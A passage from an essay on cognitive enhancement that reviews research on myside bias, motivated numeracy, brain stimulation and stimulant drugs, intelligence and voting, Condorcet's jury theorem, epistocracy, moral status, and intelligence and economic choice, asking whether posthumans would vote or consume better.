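Education and knowledge seem more likely to reduce myside bias. Students who had spent longer at university showed less of it in one of the experiments, and *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* reports that students who already knew more about a topic were less biased in what they looked at and in the arguments they gave afterwards. These are correlations, so they do not prove that teaching people reduces the bias.

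### Are people who are good with numbers more partisan?

If intelligent people are as biased as others, they might even be worse, because they are better at finding excuses for what they want to believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. They first measured the participants' numeracy, which is both skill with numbers and a disposition to use them carefully. Then they asked each person to interpret the results of an invented experiment. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the kind of table people had to read:

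| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (223 of 298, or 75 per cent) than of the cities without it (107 of 128, or 84 per cent). A reader who compares only 223 with 107 could easily conclude that gun control increases crime.

Kahan and his colleagues presented figures like these to some participants as results for a new skin cream, and to others as results for a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They switched the column headings for half of each group, so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions. With the skin cream, people who were good with numbers were much more likely to find the correct answer. With the handgun ban, they kept this advantage only when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most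 numerate people were the most divided along party lines. Kahan and his colleagues argued that these people were using their skill selectively. An ordinary citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy, but an unpopular opinion may lose him friends, so he has a motive to find the answer his friends expect.

This result became famous, but it has not held up well. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand count one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. In one of the failures, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), people reasoned in a politically biased way, but the more numerate were no more biased than the rest. In another, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 Western Europeans a modified version of the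 experiment about immigration. Kahan and Peters replied to such failures that the effect might appear only in a large, representative sample of the American public.

Stagnaro and his co-authors therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel that one of the original authors had agreed was suitable. They used the original study's numbers and five topics, including gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. In their model, each additional unit of numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 percentage points when the answer suited people's politics and by 11.0 when it did not. On gun control alone, the pattern was the opposite of Kahan's, but it was not statistically significant.

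This study is much stronger, since it was twice as large and the researchers registered their plan in advance. In both this study and Klaczynski's work, more able people reasoned better whether or not they liked the conclusion, but the gap between how well they reasoned about welcome and unwelcome conclusions stayed the same. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* is a little more encouraging. More numerate participants were better at telling two invented studies apart, but the evidence on whether numeracy reduced their bias towards their own side was inconclusive.

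A posthuman would presumably get tables like this one right every time, leaving no room for bias. But few political questions have an answer that we can check by division. On a question such as whether a war was justified, a being could become very good at constructing arguments without becoming any fairer to the other side.

### Experiments with electricity and drugs

All the studies so far compare people as they are. To find out what enhancement does, we need experiments that change them. In the much-cited *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement*, Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) taught three groups of people invented number symbols over six days. During the training, one group received a weak electric current to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, another received it to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the third received only a sham treatment.

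The researchers measured how quickly people learned which symbol stood for the larger number, and also automaticity, meaning how far people understood the symbols without trying. According to MIT Technology Review's *Brain-Boosting Technique Might Help Some Functions While Hurting Others* (2013), on the last day people had to say which of two symbols was physically larger and ignore what it stood for. Anyone who reads the symbols automatically finds this difficult when the symbol for the smaller number is printed larger, so doing badly is a sign of automaticity. The parietal group learned fastest but had the least automaticity, while the prefrontal group learned slowly and had the most.

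"We can't ask for everything without paying a price," Cohen Kadosh told the magazine. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim. Gizmodo's *Boosting brain power comes at a price* reports that it had 19 volunteers, which is about six in each group. Cohen Kadosh also said that his team had not seen the same trade-off on some other tasks, and that better settings might reduce it.

Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*, reviewed 26 experiments of this type and classed about three-quarters of the reports as positive. Many of the samples were small, and the experiments differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results into one estimate. Several experiments also tested whether the benefit spread to other abilities. In one, five days of stimulation and practice made people better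 at judging which of two sets contained more objects, and the improvement lasted at least four months. But these people did no better than the other groups in the experiment at arithmetic or closely related tasks, which is evidence against the idea that raising one ability will raise the others.

Drugs might act more broadly. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 35 single doses of methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil, which students and office workers take to improve their performance. Each participant took each drug and a placebo in separate sessions at least a week apart, and neither participants nor experimenters knew which was which.

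In every session they tried to solve eight "knapsack" puzzles, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag with a weight limit. Suppose the bag holds 10 kilos, and there is one 6-kilo item worth £9 and two 5-kilo items worth £7 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth most per kilo, but that gets you only £9, because nothing else fits alongside the 6-kilo item. Taking the two 5-kilo items gets you £14. Bowman and her colleagues chose the task because many everyday problems, such as planning a delivery route, are difficult in a similar way.

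The drugs made people try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones after the placebo, and they moved items in and out of the bag more often. But they found the best solution no more often (about half the time), and the average value of their bags fell by a very small but statistically significant amount. Each move achieved less, by about as much as the researchers would have expected if the puzzles had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People's first attempts at filling the bag were also more random.

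Those who gained most per move on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and those who gained least tended to be above average. The correlation between a person's results on the placebo and on the drug was −0.43 for methylphenidate, −0.55 for modafinil and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. Luck alone would not explain this, because people who were lucky once should on average fall back towards the middle the next time, not below it. But the study tested only one type of puzzle and one dose of each drug, at the high end of what doctors prescribe.

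Other research on these drugs has had mixed results. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people remember what they have learned, mainly when they are tested after a delay. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that modafinil improves attention, especially in people whose attention is weaker to begin with, but may impair creative and flexible thinking. Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, add that modafinil can make sleep-deprived people overestimate how well they are doing. If wisdom includes knowing one's limits, a drug that keeps a tired surgeon alert but makes her overconfident has made her less wise in that respect.

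### What small changes can tell us about large ones

None of these interventions comes close to radical enhancement. Their effects are modest and often temporary, and they don't change the brain's basic design. A stimulant raises the level of certain chemicals in a brain that may already have about the right amount. Colzato and her colleagues describe performance as usually following an upside-down U, highest at medium levels of these chemicals, so the same dose can help one person and harm another. This would account for some of what Bowman found. We can infer little from it about a brain with far more neurons, or about a mind running on a computer.

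The evidence that favours the optimist is no easier to extend to transhuman beings. A correlation of 0.5 between memory and reasoning among people alive today does not mean that someone 20 standard deviations above average in memory would be 10 above average in reasoning. Nobody like that has existed, and she could exist only through an intervention that might change only her memory. Comparing species does not settle the question either. Humans reason far better than chimpanzees, but we also make mistakes that they cannot, such as believing in astrology.

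The trade-offs may be left over from evolution. Earp and colleagues, drawing on work by Bostrom and Sandberg, suggest that our ancestors may have had only a limited amount of some useful trait because the drawbacks of having more outweighed the benefits, and that those drawbacks may matter less now. The brain is a plausible example, since it uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but anyone with a little extra food could sustain one today. Other limits, such as the size of head that can pass through the birth canal, would not apply to a mind designed from scratch.

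Colzato and her colleagues argue that the problem goes deeper, because parts of the brain compete for limited capacity and whatever improves one function must take something from another. They interpret game theory as showing that one party's gain is another's loss, but this is true only of zero-sum games. In many other games both sides can gain, as buyers and sellers do when they trade. Limited capacity does not prevent improvement either, because a person can use the same capacity better. Colzato and her colleagues also say that a loss may go unnoticed because no one tested for it. That is a good reason to test more widely, but it also makes their claim very hard to refute. Brem, Fried and colleagues (2014), in *Is neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation a net zero-sum proposition?*, are more cautious and find the zero-sum idea helpful "only if its limits are tightly defined".

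Colzato and her colleagues have a better argument, which is that persistence conflicts with flexibility. The more completely you concentrate on a task, the more likely you are to miss something more important outside it. They report that methylphenidate makes it easier to hold an idea steady and harder to update it. This conflict doesn't seem specific to human biology. A larger mind could concentrate with one part and keep watch with another, but it would still have to decide how much of itself to give to each and when the watching part should interrupt.

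Any finite thinker will also meet problems too big for it. A knapsack puzzle with *n* items has 2ⁿ possible selections, because each item is either in the bag or out of it. Ten items give 1,024 selections, and forty give about a trillion. A mind that tried every selection, working a thousand times as fast as we do, could solve a puzzle with only about ten more items than we could in the same time. Cleverer methods do much better on many puzzles, but nobody knows one that is quick in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. So even a posthuman would sometimes have to rely on rules of thumb, and these would sometimes mislead it.

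The evolutionary explanation is probably right about some trade-offs and wrong about others. The unavoidable ones rule out a being that is as good as possible at everything, but they would not make a posthuman worse than us at anything. A much faster mind, for example, could be both quicker and more accurate than ours on every problem we can attempt, although it would still have to choose between speed and accuracy on harder problems.

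Myside bias, by contrast, does not seem to come from a lack of mental power. The intelligent students could set their opinions aside, and did so when told to. A fairer thinker would need the habit of noticing when to do this. It is not clear how to instill that habit, since even the questionnaires psychologists designed to detect open-mindedness do not identify the people who have it.

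## Would an enhanced being vote better, and should its vote count for more?

Fairness towards the other side matters especially in politics, where voters decide how other people will live. A posthuman might know far more than we do about taxes, wars and epidemics and still vote as a blind partisan. But if it did vote better than we do, some people would conclude that it should have more votes.

### Four standards for a good vote

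People who call a vote good may mean any of four things. They may mean that it serves the voter's own interests, on the theory that each of us is the best guardian of our own. They may mean that it serves the common good, or that it rests on knowledge, so that the voter has good grounds for expecting the results she wants. Or they may mean that it expresses the will of a citizen who has as much say as anyone else, which it does even if she chooses badly.

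Suppose a town holds a referendum on a bypass. Ruth, who owns a petrol station on the old main road, reads all the traffic studies. She concludes, correctly, that the bypass would make the town safer and richer but would ruin her, so she votes against it. Her vote is well informed and serves her interests, but it goes against the common good. It also expresses an equal citizen's will as fully as any other vote. Her neighbour Tom votes for the bypass because he has heard a false rumour that a football stadium will come with it. His vote helps the town, though he doesn't know how, and it harms his own interests if the new road lowers the value of his house.

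A better mind would have prevented Tom's mistake, but it would not have changed Ruth's vote, because she had made no mistake about the facts. Enhancement would probably make voters more knowledgeable and better at protecting their interests. It would serve the common good only if they also cared about other people, or if their interests happened to match everyone else's. Someone who expected to live to 300 might vote for careful long-term climate policy, which would benefit the rest of us, but also for strong protection of fortunes built up over two centuries, which might not. Enhancement could not make anyone better than Tom at expressing an equal citizen's will.

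### Intelligence, turnout and party

Psychologists have studied how voting varies with intelligence among ordinary people, though they cannot study how posthumans vote. *Childhood intelligence predicts voter turnout, voting preferences, and political involvement in adulthood* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) uses a survey that follows people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. At ten, they took tests of vocabulary, memory for digits and completing patterns. Of these people, 6,352 answered questions about their politics at 34, including whether they had voted in the 2001 general election.

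Each additional standard deviation of childhood intelligence raised the odds of having voted by 38 per cent. About 64 per cent of the group had voted, and an increase of that size would raise a 64 per cent chance of voting to about 71 per cent. After allowing for occupational class, the odds rose by about a quarter. More intelligent people were also more likely to sign petitions and attend demonstrations. Denny and Doyle (2008), in *Political Interest, Cognitive Ability and Personality*, also found a link between ability and turnout in the 1997 election. But people who are more likely to vote don't necessarily vote well, and an ignorant person who votes in every election does more harm than one who stays at home.

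Average childhood scores differed a little between the parties' supporters. Liberal Democrat and Green voters averaged about 108, Conservatives 104, Labour voters 103, and supporters of the UK Independence Party just under 100. The samples for the small parties were tiny, with only 78 Greens. Once Deary and colleagues allowed for social class, the difference between Green and Labour voters was no longer statistically significant, but the difference between Liberal Democrat and Labour voters remained significant.

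Dawson and Baker (2023), in *Cognitive ability and voting behaviour in the 2016 UK referendum*, studied a simpler choice, the vote on leaving the European Union. They analysed the votes of 6,366 people living in couples, who had taken tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning some years earlier. In the lowest-scoring tenth, 40 per cent had voted Remain, compared with about 73 per cent in the highest-scoring tenth. After they allowed for education, income, newspapers, party and personality, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 5.5 percentage points more likely to have voted Remain. Even so, about 36 per cent of Leave voters scored higher than the average Remain voter. Ability had no significant relationship with turnout this time, perhaps because turnout was unusually high.

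In 463 of the couples, one partner voted Leave and the other Remain. The partner with the higher score was more likely to be the Remain voter, even though they lived in the same place and presumably heard much of the same news. Dawson and Baker suggest that the campaign contained much misinformation, particularly on the Leave side, and that more able people were better at resisting it. This is plausible, but they did not measure which false claims their participants believed. They concede that more able people may instead have voted Remain because they trusted the government and experts more, as the prime minister, the chancellor and ten Nobel prize-winning economists all backed Remain.

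Carl, Richards and Heath, in *Leave and Remain voters' knowledge of the EU after the referendum*, tested a large representative sample on 15 true-or-false statements about the EU. Remain voters scored slightly higher on a short test of reasoning about probability, but on average Leave voters knew just as much about the EU.

*Are Leave Voters Less Knowledgeable About The EU Than Remain Voters?* (Carl, 2018) found that Leave and Remain voters both did better when the correct answer suited their side. For example, it suited Leave that Britain could not sign its own trade deals while it was a member, and it suited Remain that no more than a tenth of government spending went to the EU. Education and an interest in politics helped people a good deal with neutral statements but very little with the convenient ones. A rival survey found Leave voters less accurate on most subjects, but Carl suspects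 that it asked more questions whose answers suited Remain, so the two surveys do not settle which side knew more.

### Does intelligence change people's politics?

A correlation between intelligence and political opinions might come from upbringing, since clever children often have educated parents who pass on their views. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (2024), studying over 300 Minnesota families, some of which had adopted children. They measured the children's IQ at about 15 and their political views in their early thirties.

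Across the whole sample, a rise of one standard deviation in IQ went with a shift of 0.35 standard deviations to the left on a combined scale of political views. Between siblings in the same family, the shift was 0.26. The researchers also used polygenic scores, which estimate a person's genetic tendency towards a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants. Children inherit a random selection of their parents' variants. So among children whose parents have similar scores, differences in the children's own scores work rather like a random experiment, and upbringing cannot explain them.

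This method gave a shift of 0.54, though Edwards and colleagues warn that the true effect is probably smaller. The sample was small for the purpose, and small samples tend to produce statistically significant results only when they overestimate the effect. The same genes may also influence politics in other ways, such as through personality. The two best-supported effects were more liberal views on social questions and less sympathy for authoritarian views.

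Higher intelligence probably does move some people's politics, at least in modern Minnesota, but this is not evidence that the resulting opinions are correct. More intelligent people may know more facts, in which case their opinions deserve some extra weight. They may also have different interests. An engineer who can find work in any European city gains more from open borders than a man who competes with new arrivals for a warehouse job, and both may be voting sensibly for themselves. Or more intelligent people may be better at noticing which opinions carry prestige. Edwards and his co-authors mention all these possibilities and conclude that they have learned only "what smart people choose to believe".

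The results on economic policy also count against treating intelligence as a guide to which policies are right. Earlier studies, taken together, had found a very small tendency for more intelligent people to hold conservative views on taxes and spending, but Edwards and his colleagues found the opposite. They speculate that intelligent people who moved left over social questions then adopted their new allies' economic views. People do follow their parties in this way. Before Richard Nixon introduced price controls, 37 per cent of Republican activists supported them, and afterwards 82 per cent did, although the economic effects of price controls had presumably not changed.

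We could learn more by comparing well-informed people with badly informed people who are otherwise alike. The political scientist Larry Bartels did this for six American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). He estimated how each group of voters would have voted if all its members had been as well informed as its best-informed members. By his estimates, sitting presidents or their parties did about five percentage points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats nearly two points better. This comes closer to measuring the effect of knowledge, though informed people may still differ from less informed people in ways that Bartels could not measure. But knowledge would not settle every political question. Carl remarks that it would be hard to test what people know about the long-term value of national sovereignty. Two voters could agree on every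 consequence of leaving the EU and still disagree about whether self-government justified leaving.

### How a crowd can beat an expert

Even if a posthuman usually judged political questions better than any of us, it might not judge them better than all of us together. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose an odd number *n* of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

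P = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

where *k* is the number of people who get the answer right. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, which is better than any of them alone. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

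With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A being that was right 90 per cent of the time would be far better than any one of these voters but worse than the majority of them. A majority vote among about 40 of them would match it. A being that was right 99 per cent of the time would do better than the 101, but about 130 voters would match it.

The theorem depends on strong conditions. There must be a correct answer that does not depend on how people vote, and people must vote for the answer they believe to be correct, which Ruth did not do. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong. If the 101 voters were each right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Their errors must also be independent, so that one person's mistake does not make another person's more likely.

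Real voters often make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose that on one question in five, a convincing false story goes round, and each voter then has only a 30 per cent chance of being right. On the other questions each has a 67.5 per cent chance. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority does much worse than before:

| Number of voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, with the false stories |
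|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 73% |
| 41 | 90% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

Adding voters cannot raise the figure above 80 per cent, because whenever a false story spreads, it fools most of them. A being that was right 90 per cent of the time would now beat an electorate of any size. Dawson and Baker make the same distinction when they discuss the referendum. Individual errors tend to cancel out when people are merely ignorant, but not when they are misinformed.

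If our only aim is to get the right answer, and voters' errors are independent, the best rule gives each voter a weight proportional to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. A being that is right 90 per cent of the time should then have about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, and a being that is right 99 per cent of the time should have about 11 times the weight. These weights are modest for such a large difference in ability, and they would have little effect on the outcome. If the being that is right 90 per cent of the time joined our 101 voters, giving it 5.4 votes instead of one would raise the majority's chance of being right from about 98 to about 99 per cent. In an electorate of millions, the effect would be negligible.

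The extra votes also wouldn't help much against a false story, which would typically leave about 70 of the 101 voters on the wrong side. The being could do more good by telling people that the story was false, although they might not believe it. Large numbers of enhanced voters would have more influence, but they might all have the same blind spots if they came from the same clinic or social class. Exact copies of a single mind would be an extreme case, since a thousand of them might contribute no more independent judgement than one. A later section considers whether such copies have a claim to separate votes.

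### Diversity and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page, in a 2004 paper, seemed to show that a mixed group could beat a group of the ablest people. They simulated problem-solvers searching for high values on a circle of 2,000 points. Each solver had three step lengths, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the points that far ahead, moved whenever one had a higher value, and stopped when none did. The next solver started where the last one had stopped. Ten solvers chosen at random typically reached a slightly higher value than the ten that had done best on their own. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places.

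Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect, and defenders of democracy, notably the political theorist Hélène Landemore, have used it to argue for including everyone in political decisions. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has hardly any content, because its assumptions make the random group's win unsurprising. They guarantee that whenever a group is stuck short of the best answer, somebody in the population can improve on it, and that the random group is large enough to include that person. The "ablest" group consists in effect of copies of the single best solver, who can't help one another when they get stuck. Thompson also argued that the simulation mainly illustrates the well-known benefits of adding randomness to a search.

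Experts with the same training may still miss the same things, but her criticism means that we cannot appeal to a general law that diversity beats ability. The theorem also assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer, so it would not apply to a posthuman that did. On the hardest problems even a posthuman would sometimes get stuck, and people with different habits of thought might then be useful to it. In politics, they would be useful only where people could recognise a better answer. Every solver in the simulation agrees about which points are higher, but Ruth and the rest of her town do not agree about the bypass.

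### Rule by the knowledgeable

The American philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent government. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a man of murder without listening to the evidence. The defendant could reasonably object to the verdict even if it happened to be correct. Elections also expose people to force, since governments tax them, imprison them and send them to war. Yet most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, because a single vote almost never changes the result.

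Brennan concludes that we should prefer epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, if it would produce better government than democracy. Under an epistocracy, citizens might have to pass an exam before they could vote, or educated people might have additional votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861. The government might also let everyone vote and then estimate, much as Bartels did, what the same electorate would have chosen if it had been better informed. This last version needs no ruling class, but somebody would have to decide what counts as informed.

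Dawson and Baker briefly consider restricting the vote by cognitive ability, which they call a "rather severe option", and suggest leaving complex decisions to experts instead. Their results would be a poor basis for either proposal. A test that excluded everyone who scored below the average Remain voter would still admit more than a third of Leave voters and exclude many Remain voters. Using it would also mean assuming that Remain was the competent choice, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

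The strongest reply to epistocracy comes from David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know what I should eat, but that does not give her the right to make me eat it. Estlund holds that political power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people will disagree about who is wise, so no ranking of citizens by wisdom could meet this condition. Equal voting avoids the problem because it does not rank citizens.

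Estlund adds that even if educated people know more, they may share a bias, perhaps from their class or race, that cancels the advantage, and we might be unable to detect it. This worry is stronger for posthumans. If only the rich could afford enhancement, the most knowledgeable voters would also be the richest. Even if enhancement were free, its users might underestimate the problems of people who still grew old and forgot things.

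Brennan answers that incompetence takes authority away, but he does not claim that knowledge gives anyone authority. He can also point out that democracy still has bosses, since a majority gives orders to the minority it has outvoted. This is a reasonable defence of keeping grossly incompetent people away from power, but it would not justify giving a posthuman more votes than a competent human. If Tom's judgement is good enough for him to vote, the posthuman can't appeal to his incompetence. It would have to argue that its greater knowledge entitles it to a greater say, and so it would have to answer Estlund's question.

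An epistocrat might reply that better results are justification enough. If a posthuman could prevent a famine by outvoting us, it would be hard to defend equal votes. Few political gains are that certain, though, and unequal votes do harm of their own. *Enhancing Human Lives* (Branford 2021) starts from relational equality, the ideal of a society in which people regard and treat one another as equals. On this view, citizens with less than a full vote would have lost something important even if government improved. Thomas thinks that the idea of enhancement largely depends on ranking people, and that transhumanists often avoid this difficulty by letting each person choose which enhancements to have. That answer may work for a memory implant but not for extra votes, which would give people who chose enhancement power over those who did not.

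### Do equal rights depend on roughly equal minds?

Equal voting may seem natural to us only because most adults have fairly similar minds. The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this possibility about civil liberties in general in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). We normally let adults make their own mistakes, but we limit the freedom of some people with intellectual disabilities for their own good, for instance by appointing a guardian to manage their money. If the gap in ability between them and us justifies this, a similar gap between us and posthumans might justify posthumans in appointing guardians for us.

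The natural reply is that competence has a threshold. Anyone who can understand a contract has the right to sign it, and someone who understands it twice as quickly has no greater right. We appoint guardians for people below the threshold, and the existence of posthumans far above it would not put us below it. Wikler answers that the threshold depends on how difficult a society makes ordinary life. If most people were enhanced, they might find 400-page tenancy agreements and tax forms that required differential equations convenient. Ordinary people would then be unable to manage their affairs, although their minds were no worse than before.

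Wikler is right that the threshold can move, but a society can choose whether to move it. Complicated forms would be somewhat more convenient for the enhanced but would take away everyone else's independence. Unenhanced people would therefore have a strong reason to keep their votes, so that they have a say in the choice. Voting also differs from managing money, because a foolish voter harms other people as well as himself. To justify taking away our votes, a posthuman would need to show that we were a danger to others, because concern for our own good would not be enough.

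The American philosopher John Rawls gave the threshold idea its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He bases equality on a "range property", which people either have or lack even though the abilities behind it vary. His example is the points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it however close they are to the centre. Rawls holds that everyone who can have a sense of justice and a conception of their own good is owed equal justice, however well they exercise these capacities. On this view, a posthuman with a superb sense of justice would be owed the same justice as Tom.

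Critics ask why having a sense of justice should matter so much if having a better one doesn't matter at all. The philosopher Ian Carter suggested an answer in 2011. He argues that to respect people as agents, we have to treat them as opaque, which means declining to examine and grade their abilities once we know they have enough. This explains why a government can insult its citizens by ranking their minds, even if the ranking is accurate. But Carter has to persuade posthumans as well as us, and they might not find the ranking insulting.

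### Could enhancement create a higher moral status?

A being's moral status concerns how much its interests and claims count in their own right. Most people think that a person has a higher moral status than a mouse, and some fear that a posthuman would rank above us as we rank above mice. Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of "dignity" that people with this fear tend to confuse: a moral status that entitles its possessor to a basic level of respect, and a kind of excellence, which people have in very different degrees. Posthumans might have more of the excellence without having a higher moral status, just as a saint has no more right than a petty thief not to be tortured. Bostrom adds that the institutions that now protect citizens from one another do not depend on everyone having equal abilities.

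Allen Buchanan defends a similar position in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argues that the status of a person depends on meeting a threshold, such as being able to respond to reasons and hold others accountable. A being that did these things much better than we do would be more capable, but still a person. To show that it had a higher status, we would have to identify a property as different from personhood as personhood is from merely being able to feel, and Buchanan doubts that anyone has.

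Nicholas Agar replies that we should not expect to be able to describe this property. A mouse cannot understand what makes a person's status higher than its own, and we might be in the same position with posthumans. The history of life has already produced beings with no moral status, beings that can feel, and persons, so Agar thinks sufficiently great enhancement would probably produce a further level. He regards this as a reason not to attempt such enhancement, because the new beings might be entitled to sacrifice our interests to theirs. His argument shows that we can't rule out a higher status, but it's a weak reason for believing in one, because we have only a few steps to extrapolate from. Buchanan can also reply that the series ends with persons because persons can recognise one another's claims.

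Buchanan accepts that the enhanced and the unenhanced might have different rights even if they have the same moral status. Children have the same moral status as adults but cannot vote, and a tourist cannot vote in the country she is visiting. So equal status does not guarantee an equal vote, and higher status would not by itself entitle a posthuman to more votes. Higher status might mean that we should rescue the posthuman first from a burning building, but we would still need a reason to let it outvote the people who live beside the bypass.

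## Would an enhanced being consume better?

Most people vote once every few years but decide every day how to spend their money and time. These decisions also affect others, because nobody else can use what one person has used up. An enhanced being might consume better than we do in four ways.

Suppose Leo spends £60 a week on wine. He would be a better consumer in one sense if he found the same bottles for £45, because he would satisfy the same preferences for less money. He might be better in a second sense if he came to want something more worth having, though this raises the question of who decides what is worth having. He would be better in a third sense if he switched to wine that took less land, water and fuel to produce, and in a fourth if he enjoyed every glass twice as much, because he would get more well-being from the same amount of wine.

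An improvement in one respect can make things worse in another. If Leo saves £15 a week, he may spend it on flights to Bordeaux. If he enjoys every glass twice as much, anyone sharing out a limited supply has a reason to give him more and his neighbours less.

### Getting what one already wants

Economists seldom criticise what people want, but they do expect people's choices to be consistent. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If you start with cocoa, you would pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to get the cocoa back. You would then have the same drink you started with, but threepence less money.

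Choices over time can conflict in a similar way. Most people discount the future, valuing a payment less the longer they have to wait for it. Someone who discounts at a steady 10 per cent a year values £110 next year, or £121 the year after, the same as £100 today. But many people also give special weight to today. Economists often represent this by multiplying the value of any later payment by a number β once, because it isn't today, and by another number δ for each period of waiting. Both numbers are usually below 1.

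Someone with a β of 0.8 and, for simplicity, a δ of 1 values £110 next week at only £88, so she takes £100 today instead. If the choice is between £100 in a year and £110 in a year and a week, she values them at £80 and £88, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, she changes her mind and takes the £100, even though she has learned nothing new.

*Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2009) reports a study of 1,066 trainee lorry drivers at an American company. The trainees chose between $80 later and a smaller sum sooner, and between a lottery and a sure payment, knowing that they might receive what they chose. In each series of risky choices, the lottery stayed the same while the sure payment rose, so a consistent person would switch to the sure payment at most once. The likelihood of consistent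 choices was about 25 per cent higher for risk and about 15 per cent higher for time among trainees in the highest quarter of IQ scores than among those in the lowest.

The higher scorers were also more patient on both β and δ. The company's repayment rule provided a test outside the laboratory. Trainees who left within a year had to repay the cost of their training, but more than half left anyway. Those in the top quarter for IQ were about twice as likely to stay for the first six months as those in the bottom quarter.

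Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gave 3,428 people, most of them students, a test of three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Frederick also asked many of the participants to choose between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. Of those who got all three questions right, 60 per cent said they would wait, compared with 35 per cent of those who got none right. Waiting earns almost 12 per cent in a month, which compounds to about 280 per cent a year.

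The gap was much smaller when the choice was between $9 now and $100 in ten years, a return of 27 per cent a year. Frederick tentatively suggests that a thoughtful person might reasonably take the $9 because of inflation or the risk of not being paid later, but has no good reason to turn down a return of 280 per cent. High scorers were no more willing than low scorers to wait for a longer massage. Perhaps they were better at spotting a bargain rather than more patient in general, although they would also pay less than half as much as low scorers for overnight delivery of a book.

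Later studies have confirmed a modest link between ability and patience. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro report that Dohmen and colleagues found it in a large, representative sample in 2010. *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* (Yeh, Myerson and Green, 2020) analysed 1,206 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and found correlations of 0.21 and 0.25 between general intelligence and patience. The larger correlation accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in patience between people. After the researchers adjusted for income and education, only four of their 11 mental tests were related to patience about both small and large sums. This adjustment may understate the link, since intelligence can affect both education and income.

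The findings on risk have held up less well. In Frederick's study, 60 per cent of high scorers would give up a sure $500 for a 15 per cent chance of $1 million, compared with only 31 per cent of low scorers. Burks and colleagues also found that more able people were more willing to take good gambles. They argued that this had to be a difference in preferences, because mistakes would make people's choices more varied without pushing them in one direction.

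*Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) explains how mistakes could make people look cautious. Imagine ten choices between a gamble and a safe option, in seven of which the gamble is worth more on average. Somebody who cares only about averages takes seven gambles, while somebody who chooses at random takes about five and so looks cautious. The paper combined 30 studies and found no credible link between cognitive ability and caution once it accounted for such mistakes. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) had found a weak link in a larger set of studies, but only where people stood to gain.

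These studies suggest that cleverer people make fewer mistakes in pursuing what they want, but don't want very different things from other people. A posthuman would presumably make fewer mistakes still. For example, it would see that 20 per cent off followed by another 25 per cent off comes to 40 per cent, not 45. *Individual differences in competent consumer choice* reports that people often misjudge such sequences and that this affects what they intend to buy. But if Leo drinks too much, helping him find cheaper alcohol doesn't make him better off.

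### Who decides which tastes are better?

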